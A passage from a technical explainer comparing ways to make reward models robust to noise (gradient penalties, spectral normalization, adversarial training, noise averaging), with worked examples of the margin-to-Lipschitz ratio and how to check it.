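| Gradient penalty | gradient norm | near the penalised points, without a guarantee | 2 to 3 times |
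| Spectral normalization or 1-Lipschitz layers | L itself | everywhere, if every component has a bound | small per step, but often requires a new network |
| Adversarial training | loss of margin under the worst change found | within distance ρ of training samples, without a guarantee | about 8 times with ten search steps |
| Averaging over noise when scoring | L of the averaged reward | everywhere, if scores are bounded and the average is exact | none in training, but often hundreds of evaluations per score |

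*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that loss penalties for robot controllers add computation only during training. The same is true for reward models, so a gradient penalty is attractive when a developer will score millions of images. For a pretrained transformer, a penalty at noisy samples is probably the easiest place to start. Bounded layers make more sense for a small reward model trained from scratch, particularly if someone needs a guarantee.

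A lower gradient norm alone doesn't show that any of these methods has worked. The earlier pair had a margin of 1.2 and L = 4, giving a margin-to-Lipschitz ratio of 0.3. If training lowers L to 1 and the margin to 0.5, the ratio rises to 0.5 and the ranking becomes more stable. If the margin instead falls to 0.3, the ratio is still 0.3 and the penalty has only rescaled the scores.

One can check a trained model by computing this ratio for held-out pairs at each noise level where the model will be used, and comparing it with the original model's. The lowest tenth of the ratios matters more than the average, because noise is most likely to reverse the rankings of the pairs in that tenth. Measuring pairwise accuracy separately on pairs that differ only in detail would show whether the model became more stable by ignoring what annotators cared about.

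Bounded layers give a guaranteed ratio of margin to L. The other training methods usually give only an estimate of L from sampled gradients, which may be too low. An adversarial search can reveal an underestimate. If it reverses a pair with a margin of 1.2 by moving each sample 0.05, then L must be at least 1.2/(2 · 0.05) = 12. If the estimate was 4, the sampled gradients missed a steep region, and the true ratio for that pair is at most 0.1 instead of 0.3.
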